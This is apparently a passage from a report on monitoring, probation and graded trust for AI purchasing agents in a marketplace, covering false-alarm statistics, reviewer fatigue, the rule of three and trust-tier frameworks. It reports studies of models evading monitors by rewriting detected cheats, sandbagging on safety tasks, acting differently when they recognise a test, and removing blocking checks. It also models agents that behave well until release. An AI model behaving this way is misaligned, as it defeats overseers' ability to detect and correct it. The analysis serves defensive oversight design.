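An agent can cause harm by failing to act. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of 580 scenarios, stronger models failed mostly by leaving out tool calls that the task required. The guards in that study had a false positive rate of 0.5% but recovered 19.9% of failures. A monitor that checks each call can't flag a missing one, so the marketplace should also compare the agent's plan with the log and raise an alarm when an order is overdue.

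Harm can also build up over several steps. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed 575 mistakes by an AI guard. The false alarms came mainly from excessive caution, such as flagging an agent that had handled suspicious content safely. The misses were more varied, and catching them required the guard to connect the user's intent, the agent's authority and the effects of several calls. The marketplace should therefore let its reviewer see the day's earlier orders as well as the current one.

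### How many alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose the marketplace has 16 agents in quarantine, and each reads 600 listings and places 20 orders a day. Together they make about 10,000 calls a day. If one of these is harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it raises about 50 false alarms a day. If it also catches only 90% of harmful calls, this averages about 56 false alarms for each real one. At five minutes per alarm, the reviews take more than four hours a day.

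A second check can dismiss most of these alarms. Suppose it rejects 90% of the false ones but also 10% of the real ones. The marketplace could also check only the riskiest calls, such as orders, messages and changes to files. If there are 1,000 of these and they include the harmful one, the results are:

| Monitoring | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the harmful call | False alarms per real one |
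|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all 10,000 calls | 50 | 90% | 56 |
| Two checks on all 10,000 calls | 5 | 81% | 6 |
| One check on 1,000 calls | 5 | 90% | 6 |
| Two checks on 1,000 calls | 0.5 | 81% | 0.6 |

The second check saves nearly four hours of work a day but misses almost twice as many harmful calls. Anthropic's measured rates show the same trade-off. At those rates, its fast filter would raise about 910 false alarms for each real one on these 10,000 calls, and both stages together would raise about 48.

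The shorter list looks better in the table only because it is assumed to contain the harmful call. If one harmful call in five is not on the list, the chance of catching a harmful call falls to 72% with one check and 65% with two. The marketplace can reduce this risk by sending some types of call to a different reviewer instead of leaving them unchecked. *Parallax* took this approach. A classifier trained to spot hostile text wrongly blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, mostly because it mistook ordinary emails and file changes for attacks. A more thorough AI reviewer wrongly blocked another four. When the system sent the types of action that the classifier handled badly straight to the AI reviewer, it blocked none of the 50.

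False alarms also add up over many rules. In Beno's test with one-sentence rules, Jev was wrong on about 2.5% of the individual judgements where no rule applied. But it checked each action against 23 rules, and one mistake was enough to interrupt the agent, so it flagged 30.6% of harmless actions. Before adding a rule, a platform should test how many more harmless actions the whole set would flag.

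An auditor should also sample the alarms that the second check dismisses. Charnock and colleagues warn that later filters can discard a correct alarm before anyone reviews it. They report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the human review in its monitoring and sometimes changes filters without measuring how many real problems the new version misses.

### Human approval and fatigue

People who decide on alarms become less careful as the requests pile up. Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because if only one request in 10,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.99% of them.

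In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

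The testers worked in a test environment and risked nothing of their own, so the manufacturer's buyer might be more careful with the manufacturer's money. Anthropic published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, which is another reason for some caution. But the difference is very large, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

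Users think harder about plans than about individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The marketplace could therefore ask the manufacturer's buyer to approve the weekly purchasing plan, and then ask again only about orders that depart from it. It should also limit the number of requests in one sitting. A reviewer responsible for three agents, each producing 20 drafts a day, would get 60 requests a day, and the testers caught almost nothing after 50.

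The marketplace can test its reviewers by adding invented bad orders to the queue and automatically cancelling any that a reviewer approves. If a reviewer catches only 4 of 20, the marketplace should stop counting that person's approval as a strong safeguard. The invented orders take up some of the reviewer's time, but they give the reviewer a reason to stay alert.

Random sampling works well for finding common faults. If 5% of the agent's orders have the wrong quantity, a reviewer who carefully reads 50 randomly chosen orders has about a 92% chance of finding at least one error. But if only one of the day's 10,000 calls is harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the agent caused no rare harm.

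### Which details to publish

Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents so that they can't game the alarms, much as financial auditors don't announce what will trigger a closer look. But owners have a strong interest in knowing the standards their agents must meet. If the standards are secret, the manufacturer can't correct its agent or show that the marketplace has made a mistake.

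Some evidence supports keeping the detectors secret. Charnock and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic had a model rewrite cheats that a monitor had detected, and let the model read the monitor's reasoning between attempts. About 40% of the cheats then fell below the severity threshold. The monitor remained effective when the model had only one attempt. Anthropic considers repeated rewriting unrealistically hostile, but an agent in quarantine for weeks may have many chances to learn from refusals.

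Keeping a monitor secret can also hide its flaws. In its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even when it warned them about the attack. Anthropic could fix such flaws only because it had let an outsider test the monitors. A platform should therefore give an independent auditor full access to its monitors, under a confidentiality agreement.

With such an auditor in place, the platform can divide its published rules from its secret detectors like this:

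| Publish to owners | Show only to auditors |
|---|---|
| Limits on orders and spending | Thresholds for statistical alarms |
| Forbidden conduct, with examples | Which listings are planted |
| What the log contains and who reads it | Which orders reviewers will sample |
| What happens after an alarm, and how soon | The AI reviewer's scores and reasoning |

An alarm from a secret detector should lead to a review, but only a breach of a published rule should count against the agent. Otherwise the detector's threshold becomes a rule that nobody could have known about. Suppose a secret detector raises an alarm because the agent ordered three times its usual amount, and the manufacturer explains that it has opened a new production line. The agent has broken no published rule, so the marketplace should close the alarm without a mark on the agent's record.

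The separation is less clear for AI reviewers, because the examples that help an owner understand a rule can also be part of the reviewer's instructions. The marketplace can publish some examples and give others only to the reviewer.

Existing designs differ on how much a refusal should reveal. *StepGuard* tests a design that keeps the guard's reasoning from the agent. Wu and colleagues' design gives the agent a reason, and in the two cases they describe in detail, that reason led the agent to a safe way of finishing the task. The marketplace could name the published rule behind a refusal, for example "over the $200 limit", without giving the reviewer's score or the wording that raised suspicion.

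### Responding to an alarm

Expelling an agent after one alarm would be a poor policy when most alarms are false. Tomašev and colleagues propose graded responses for a whole market, from higher fees and slower service for particular agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. For a single agent, the marketplace could go through these steps:

1. Slow it down. Hold the suspicious order and send new ones for approval, but let the agent continue to read listings.
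2. Freeze it if a second check confirms the alarm or the possible loss is large. Suspend its key, including for any sub-agents, and hold all orders that haven't yet gone to suppliers.
3. Preserve the evidence. Copy the agent's machine before the nightly wipe, along with the log and the listings it read, and ask the manufacturer to keep its own records.
4. Decide. A named person determines within a fixed time whether the cause was a false alarm, a fault, a hostile listing or deliberate misconduct.
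5. Resume, restrict or expel the agent, and tell the owner which published rule the decision rests on.

Restarting an agent to fix a fault can destroy the evidence of what caused it, so the marketplace should save that evidence first. If the manufacturer runs other copies of the same version, the marketplace should also send those copies' orders for approval until it knows the cause.

Freezing an agent at the first alarm would make quarantine nearly unusable. With one check on all calls, each of the 16 agents would get about three false alarms a day. If each alarm led to a four-hour freeze, a harmless agent would be idle for about half the day. With two checks on the short list, it would be wrongly frozen about once a month.

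The review also has to happen in time. Charnock and colleagues note that monitoring often happens after the event, when the harm may already have occurred. The marketplace should run its quick checks before an order leaves and finish the slower ones within the 24-hour hold. It shouldn't rely on the agent to repair any damage. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed the agent what its command had changed and let it undo the damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, and harm remained in 33 of the other 36.

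Repeated blocks can also be grounds for stopping an agent. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and refers the case to a person. The marketplace can't simply copy these limits for a long probation. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, an agent that makes 620 calls a day would reach 20 blocks in about eight days without doing anything wrong. A daily limit, or one that counts only confirmed breaches, would work better.

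Tomašev and colleagues call for a procedure that lets an agent resume safely after a false alarm, since simply switching it back on can cause new errors. While the purchasing agent was frozen, prices may have changed, and the manufacturer's buyer may have ordered the missing bearings by phone. The agent may also have sent the same order again because it never got a confirmation. The marketplace should cancel duplicates, ask the manufacturer to confirm the remaining held orders, and let the agent reload current prices and stock before it places new ones. The marketplace can release the held orders a few at a time, then restore the agent's earlier limits.

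When a false alarm freezes an agent, the marketplace should mark the alarm as false in the log and keep the original entry, so that an auditor can count how often each detector is wrong. It should also exclude the frozen days from the agent's working record, because the agent had no chance to behave well or badly on those days. If the freeze would delay the agent's release, the owner needs a way to appeal.

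## What a clean probation record proves

Suppose the purchasing agent has placed 300 orders while in quarantine and reviewers have found no failures, meaning orders that do harm or break a published rule. This record makes a high failure rate unlikely, but an agent that fails on one order in 200 would still have about a 22% chance of completing 300 orders without a failure.

### The rule of three

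Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances on the next, the probability of n clean tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

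p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, an agent that completes n independent tasks without a failure has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A record of 300 clean tasks therefore supports a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. With fewer cases, it is better to solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, which gives a limit of 14% for 20 clean tasks.

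The 5% matters when a platform judges many agents. Of 100 agents that each fail on 1% of tasks, about five would complete 300 tasks without a failure, and the platform couldn't tell them from better agents.

A limit of 1% may also be too high. At 20 orders a day, it allows one bad order every five days, while 0.1% allows one every 50 days. The marketplace should first decide which rate it can accept and then work out how many tasks to require. The purchasing agent would need 150 days to complete 3,000 orders.

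A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the agent would need roughly 474 tasks instead of 300 to support a limit of 1%. If the marketplace instead reset the count to zero after each failure and waited for 300 clean orders in a row, an agent that fails on 1% of orders would eventually pass by luck, after about 1,940 orders (97 days) on average. The marketplace should count every task and set the rule before probation begins.

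The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, lists two questions to ask about any report of zero events: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they follow for how long? If monitoring catches a fraction d of failures, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (d × n). For 300 clean orders, the limit is 1.2% if two checks together catch 81% of failures, and 5% if a tired reviewer catches only one bad order in five.

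Earlier experience can also change the estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for combining it with the new record. Suppose the marketplace has seen similar agents fail on about 0.5% of orders, and counts that experience as one failure in 200 orders. Adding 300 clean orders makes it one failure in 500, so the expected failure rate is 0.2% and the 95% limit is about 0.6%. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, however, and experience with last year's agents may be a poor guide to a new model.

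Winkler and colleagues also warn that a high estimate is not always cautious. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Estimating the false-positive rate with the rule of three put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, but the researchers put it at 5.3%. A marketplace that assumes the highest plausible rate of false alarms would likewise be too quick to dismiss a real alarm.

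### Why weeks are a poor measure

The strength of the evidence from a clean 30-day probation depends on how many tasks the agent completes. If the purchasing agent places 20 orders a day, it completes 600, and a clean record supports a failure rate below 0.5%. An agent that places one order a day completes only 30, which supports a failure rate below about 10%. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moved low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. No patient had a cardiac arrest in six months, but only 100 patients were moved in that time, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the risk.

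Harm that can happen whether or not the agent is working on an order, such as a leak through a connection that stays open, should be measured over time. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, similarly uses different calculations for risks per patient and risks per year of treatment. Thirty days without a leak is evidence for a rate below about one leak every ten days, however many orders the agent has placed.

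A short probation can also miss events such as a price rise or the end of a financial quarter, even if the agent completes many tasks. The marketplace could therefore require both a minimum number of tasks and a minimum time on probation.

### When 300 orders count for fewer

If the purchasing agent orders the same bolts from the same supplier 300 times, the marketplace has learned mostly about that one order. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such repetition. When tasks come in groups of m similar ones, and r measures how strongly results within a group resemble one another (from 0 to 1), the effective number is

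n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Suppose the 300 orders consist of ten kinds of order, with 30 of each. If r is 0.1, they provide as much evidence as about 77 independent orders and support a failure rate below 3.9%. If r is 0.5, they provide as much evidence as about 19 and only support a failure rate below 14%. The marketplace won't know r exactly, but it can see from the log how repetitive the orders were.

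It can also apply the calculation to each kind of task separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same practice in drug safety, where analysts calculate limits for patients of a particular age or sex. If only 40 of the purchasing agent's 300 orders went to new suppliers, its record with new suppliers supports a limit of 7.5%. If only five orders involved a hostile listing, the agent could fall for 45% of such listings and still have a 5% chance of handling all five correctly. The missing certificate concerned hostile inputs, so the total of 300 would be misleading.

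Agents' results can also be dependent because the agents share a model. If five copies of the agent each complete 60 varied orders, the marketplace can pool them as 300 orders by one version. But it can't assume that the copies will fail at different times, because a listing that misleads one will probably mislead all five. Agents with different owners may have the same weakness if they use the same model. Conduct varies widely between models. On CheatBench, a benchmark of how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, the probability of cheating ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Good conduct by 50 agents that all use one model is therefore weaker evidence about a 51st agent with a different model than the number suggests.

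The hardest problem is that agents do different work after release than in quarantine. In quarantine, the purchasing agent places $200 orders for stock items. After release, it may order custom parts for $5,000 and negotiate in free text, and no number of small stock orders can show how well it will do either. Singh and colleagues give a hypothetical case of a robot controller that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator had idealised the gripper. They also cite research on models with a hidden fault that perform normally until a particular trigger appears, so tests without the trigger would not reveal the fault, however many were run.

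Even the way a task is described can affect an agent's performance. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, whom the post quotes, says there is no evidence that the difference was strategic. Whatever the reason, a platform that had tested the model on only one kind of task would have misjudged its performance on the other.

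### Testing a 95% threshold

Some platforms may prefer to judge an agent by how often people accept its suggestions. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) widens agents' authority in steps. An agent that needs approval for every action becomes eligible to act without it if people accept more than 95% of its recommendations over at least four weeks. The agent must also pass security checks and have no critical incidents.

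Suppose the purchasing agent makes 200 recommendations in four weeks and the manufacturer's buyer accepts 192 of them, or 96%. The Wilson interval estimates the range of long-run acceptance rates that fit this result:

(a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here a is the observed rate, 0.96, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives an interval from 92.3% to 98.0%. The agent has passed, but its long-run rate could well be below the threshold.

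With a sample of 200 recommendations, the test often passes agents that should fail and fails agents that should pass. An agent with a true rate of 94% would pass about 23% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about 28% of the time. For the whole interval to lie above 95%, the buyer would have to accept at least 197 of the 200 recommendations. If acceptance stayed at 96%, the agent would need about 1,825 recommendations, or around 36 weeks at ten per working day.

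The announcement of the framework sets minimum stays in weeks but no minimum number of recommendations. An agent that made only 20 recommendations in four weeks and had all of them accepted would pass, though its record would be consistent with a true rejection rate of up to 14%. The announcement describes a healthcare IT team that, by the end of the first month, approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations without modification. It doesn't give the number of recommendations, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the approval rate.

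A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the acceptance rate still wouldn't measure safety. Suppose 2% of the agent's recommendations are harmful, and the buyer catches one in five of these and accepts everything else. The acceptance rate is then 99.6%. Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests that such poor detection is possible. A buyer may also reject a safe order because a colleague prefers a different supplier.

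The threshold also counts every rejection equally. An agent that makes 200 recommendations can have nine rejected and still pass, whether the buyer objected to delivery dates or to attempts to send money to an unknown account. The framework's ban on critical incidents should catch the payment attempts if somebody recognises them. The marketplace should record the reason for each rejection and use planted bad orders to estimate how many harmful recommendations the buyer misses. It can then use the acceptance rate to measure whether the agent is useful to the manufacturer.

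### Agents that behave until release

The calculations so far assume that the agent fails at the same rate before and after release, which may not be true of some harmful agents. A dishonest owner could run an honest agent during probation and change its instructions later. An agent might also have an unintended fault that appears only with large orders. In both cases, the agent builds up a clean record in quarantine.

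Suppose 2% of the agents that enter are harmful, and each of these misbehaves on 1% of its tasks. For simplicity, harmless agents never fail, and the marketplace notices every failure. A harmful agent then has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, of completing 300 clean tasks. Among the agents that do complete them, the harmful share is

(0.02 × 0.049) ÷ (0.02 × 0.049 + 0.98) ≈ 0.1%.

Probation has reduced the harmful share by a factor of about 20. Now suppose that half of the harmful agents behave until release. All of these complete the 300 tasks, so the harmful share among survivors is

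(0.01 + 0.01 × 0.049) ÷ (0.01 + 0.01 × 0.049 + 0.98) ≈ 1.1%.

The table gives the harmful share among survivors for other lengths of probation.

| Clean tasks required | No harmful agents wait | 10% of them wait | 50% of them wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.74% | 0.87% | 1.37% |
| 300 | 0.10% | 0.29% | 1.06% |
| 600 | 0.005% | 0.21% | 1.01% |
| 3,000 | under 0.001% | 0.20% | 1.01% |

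If half of the harmful agents wait until after probation to misbehave, extending probation from 300 tasks to 3,000 lowers the share of harmful agents among those with clean records from 1.06% to 1.01%. For the purchasing agent, this would mean another 135 days in quarantine. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, admitting an agent is better than refusing it if its chance of being harmful is below about 2%, and after 300 clean tasks that chance is already about 1.1%. The extra months would therefore mostly keep harmless agents in quarantine as false holds.

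The marketplace can't learn from probation records how many agents are waiting until release to do harm, because these agents' records look the same as those of harmless agents. It can only find out from what happens after release or from evidence gathered elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have tested whether recent models can recognise an evaluation and whether they then act differently. The evidence that they can recognise one is fairly strong. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and agent tasks came from a test or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google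 did better than its predecessors.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would recognise unprompted. The real-use records came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's own users send. Still, other methods support the same conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found internal signals in each that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

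The ability to detect tests seems to be spreading among AI models. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

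It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas where following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. However, the models only chose between two written options, many of them were old or small, and the wording of the rules varied with the value.

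*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in 7% when the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% against 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

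OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the test measured changed its results significantly, but telling it only that it was being tested did not. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test moved the results in opposite directions. This may partly explain peralice's result, since that prompt also included a description of what the benchmark measured.

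A probation record can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it will be after release. The record may still help the marketplace compare agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The marketplace could more confidently rank two agents by safety than claim that either will fail on fewer than 1% of orders.

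An agent in quarantine can easily tell that it is on probation, because the marketplace publishes the rules and a $200 limit with a 24-hour hold is easy to notice. It matters more whether the purchasing agent can recognize planted listings. If it can tell that a hostile listing is a test, handling that listing correctly is weak evidence of what it will do with a real one.

### Partial remedies

More varied and realistic tasks help reveal faults that appear only in certain conditions. The marketplace could base planted listings on hostile ones it has found in the past, spread them across suppliers and product types, and set a minimum number of clean tasks for each kind of order. The total grows quickly, since requiring 300 clean tasks for each of ten kinds of order would take 3,000.

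OpenAI warns that one generation of models may accept a test environment that the next easily identifies as artificial. It has tried starting tests from real conversations and using another model to simulate the tools' replies, but inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the simulation. The marketplace could check its planted listings the way Li and colleagues check benchmarks, by mixing them with real ones and asking a model to pick them out. If the model does much better than chance, the listings need replacing. A poor score is less conclusive because the model may not be answering honestly, a possibility Li and colleagues have not tested.

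Checks after release can catch an agent that waited until then to misbehave, provided it doesn't know which orders the marketplace will examine. Suppose the purchasing agent starts to misbehave on 1% of its 20 daily orders, and the marketplace thoroughly examines one order a day at random. On average, the marketplace would catch the agent after 100 days and 2,000 orders, 20 of them bad. If the agent misbehaved on 20% of its orders, the marketplace would catch it after about five days. Examining more orders would catch the agent sooner but would take up staff time that the release was supposed to free.

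Evidence from suppliers' complaints is easier to collect, but some suppliers won't notice a problem or bother to report it. Drug safety monitoring has the same limitation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using rates of voluntary reports to judge how common a side effect is. A marketplace should investigate complaints, but it shouldn't treat a lack of them as evidence of a low failure rate.

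Evidence from outside the quarantine can reduce the share of agents that wait, which a longer probation can't do. If a separate investigation identified half of the remaining harmful agents in the example and wrongly accused no harmless ones, the harmful share would fall from about 1.1% to about 0.5%. The investigation might check the owner's history and the agent's records from another marketplace, or use adversarial tests. In OpenAI's tests, AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for conditions in which a model misbehaves, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records.

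Outside evidence also has weaknesses. The manufacturer may submit only favourable records, and a record from another site may describe an older version of the agent or one with different tools. When an adversarial search finds no failures, there is no simple equivalent of the rule of three for bounding the failure rate, because the search's attempts aren't a random sample of the agent's future work.

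The marketplace can also raise an agent's spending cap slowly, which limits what the agent gains by waiting for release. Suppose full access allows an agent to spend $64,000 a day and a fault takes three days to notice. An agent that gets full access at release could misspend $192,000. If the cap instead starts at $8,000 and doubles every 15 days, the loss at first is at most $24,000, and the agent reaches $64,000 after 45 days. The larger orders also provide evidence that the quarantine couldn't. But a patient owner can still wait for the highest cap, and a harmless agent would be unable to do all the work its owner needs during those 45 days.

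## Promotion to full access, and demotion

Once the purchasing agent has a clean record, someone at the marketplace has to decide what it may do next and what would make it lose those permissions. Two published schemes set rules for both decisions. The Agentic Trust Framework relies mainly on how an agent has behaved at work, while Baxi's Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy relies on test scores.

### Four levels and five gates

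The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security association, published the Agentic Trust Framework in February 2026. Josh Woodruff, a research fellow at the association, wrote it for companies that run their own agents. In April, Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) announced an agreement to transfer the framework to the association's AI foundation, with Woodruff still leading the work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released in June for open peer review, fits the framework into the association's wider rules for agents.

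Woodruff named the four levels after jobs, so that managers would think of agents as employees who earn responsibility.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry out those a person approves | Approve every action | 4 weeks, with over 95% of recommendations accepted |
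| Senior | Carry out approved types of action within limits | Receive a notice after each action | 8 weeks without a critical incident |
| Principal | Act independently within its domain | Set strategy and decide unusual cases | Top level |

An agent therefore needs at least 14 weeks to reach the top level. In Woodruff's purchasing example, a Junior agent prepares purchase orders, a Senior agent reorders stock, and a Principal agent optimises a complex supply chain. Full access to the marketplace is closest to the Senior level, because admitted agents still have limits.

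To be promoted, an agent must pass five gates as well as serve the required time. The requirements are stricter for higher levels.

| Gate | To become Junior | Added for Senior | Added for Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Over 99% availability | Over 95% accuracy, over 99.5% availability | Over 99% accuracy, over 99.9% availability |
| Security | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Penetration test | Adversarial testing |
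| Business value | Success measures, a baseline, stakeholder approval | Calculated return on investment | Nothing more |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | Causes analysed, fixes verified | Nothing more |
| Sign-off | Technical owner, business owner | Security team | Risk committee |

Woodruff's security gate requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, but a Senior agent already acts without approval. That is too late for the purchasing agent, which the marketplace quarantined because nobody had shown how it handles hostile inputs. The marketplace should require adversarial testing before it lets the agent order without approval.

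The performance gate is also unclear. It requires 95% accuracy, but the description of the Junior level requires 95% acceptance. These differ because a buyer can accept a wrong order. Availability matters less to a marketplace. A rate of 99.5% allows about 3.4 hours of downtime in four weeks, which mostly inconveniences the manufacturer.

The marketplace can also leave the manufacturer to judge whether an agent is worth running. A company has good reason to stop running an agent that saves it nothing, but if a marketplace kept the agent in quarantine for that, its reason would be unrelated to harm.

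The announcement supports the framework with one anecdote. An automated workflow with too many privileges had nearly caused an incident at a healthcare organisation. Its IT team then gave a new agent read-only access for two weeks and let it recommend actions for four. Woodruff doesn't name the organisation, compare the agent with another one or give incident rates. The account also ends while people are still approving every action, so it provides no evidence about promotion to Senior or Principal.

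Demotion gets much less detail. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent, and Woodruff wants every system to be able to fall back to a lower level of autonomy when there are problems. He also asks for a manual stop that works in under a second. The announcement doesn't define a significant incident, specify how many levels an agent loses or explain how it can regain them. It also has no rule for an agent whose model has changed. A platform that adopts the framework should settle these points in writing before it promotes any agent.

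### Requesting a higher tier

Baxi makes promotion a request that software can process. When an agent asks for a higher tier, the platform goes through these steps:

1. It reduces each of the agent's certified scores according to the age of the certificate.
2. If the reduced scores are still high enough for the requested tier, it grants access without a new test.
3. Otherwise, it runs all three robustness tests, at a difficulty set for that tier.
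4. If the new scores are high enough, it records them and grants access.
5. If they are too low, it refuses and reports how far each score fell short.

As at entry, the lowest of the three results determines the tier. An honest owner can learn what to improve from the report in step 5. But the procedure doesn't limit how often an agent may apply, so an owner could keep applying until the agent passed by luck. Baxi would draw the questions from a large and changing collection, which makes the answers harder to memorise but doesn't prevent lucky passes.

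Step 2 has a more serious fault. Tests for higher tiers are harder, but the procedure doesn't check which test produced the old scores. Suppose tier 3 requires a score of 0.90, and an agent scores 0.95 on all three of the easier tests for tier 1. If scores lose 1% a day, the agent could ask for tier 3 at any time in the next five days and get it without taking the harder tests. The platform should record the difficulty of each test and accept only scores from tests at least as hard as those for the requested tier.

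The request does not take the agent's conduct into account. Baxi distrusts records of past work because an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. That is a good reason to test the agent, but the marketplace should also require its record. Under these rules, an agent that had cheated three suppliers could keep its tier as long as it did well in its audits.

### Does promotion make agents safer?

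Baxi offers a proof that his tiers give owners a reason to invest in robustness. He assumes that an agent earns an equal share of the business in every tier open to it, and that higher tiers pay more per task. Access to a tier depends only on robustness scores, so improving any other skill adds nothing to the agent's profit.

The conclusion is built into the profit formula, which gives no reward for improvement between thresholds. With thresholds at 0.70 and 0.90, an agent earns nothing by raising its score from 0.72 to 0.85. In a real market, a purchasing agent that finds cheaper bearings would probably win more business within its own tier. Baxi acknowledges that the incentive weakens if most of the business is in the lowest tier, or if too many agents qualify for the higher ones. On the marketplace, if $4,000 a day covers everything the manufacturer buys, it has little reason to seek promotion.

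A second theorem is meant to show that the whole market stays at least as safe while it grows. Baxi measures its safety by averaging the agents' weakest scores, with more weight for agents that could cause larger losses. Suppose the market has one agent with a score of 0.90 and an exposure of $4,000. Another then enters a lower tier with a score of 0.60 and an exposure of $2,000. The average becomes

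(4,000 × 0.90 + 2,000 × 0.60) ÷ 6,000 = 0.80,

so the market has become less safe by Baxi's own measure. His proof shows only that the newcomer adds something positive to the total, which doesn't stop the average from falling.

Total exposure also grows with each release. Ten agents with daily caps of $64,000 each could together misspend $640,000 a day, and they might all do so at once if they use the same model. The marketplace should therefore limit how much exposure it adds each month, in total and for each model. When it reaches the limit, some qualified agents will have to wait.

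### Scores that lapse with time

The reduction in step 1 is exponential. After t days,

current score = certified score × e^(−λt),

where λ is the daily rate of decay. Take a certified score of 0.90, a threshold of 0.80 and a decay rate of 1% a day. The agent loses its tier when

0.90 × e^(−0.01t) = 0.80,

which gives t = ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 0.01, or about 12 days.

This kind of decay starts quickly and then slows, although Baxi writes the opposite. The score loses about 0.009 on the first day and about 0.003 on the hundredth. A platform that wants to trust recent certificates, as he intends, could leave the score unchanged for the first month and reduce it after that.

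The choice of rate matters far more than it may seem, because the agent only has to lose its margin above the threshold.

| Certified score, threshold 0.80 | Days until it lapses at 1% a day | At 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 61 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 118 |
| 1.00 | 22 | 223 |

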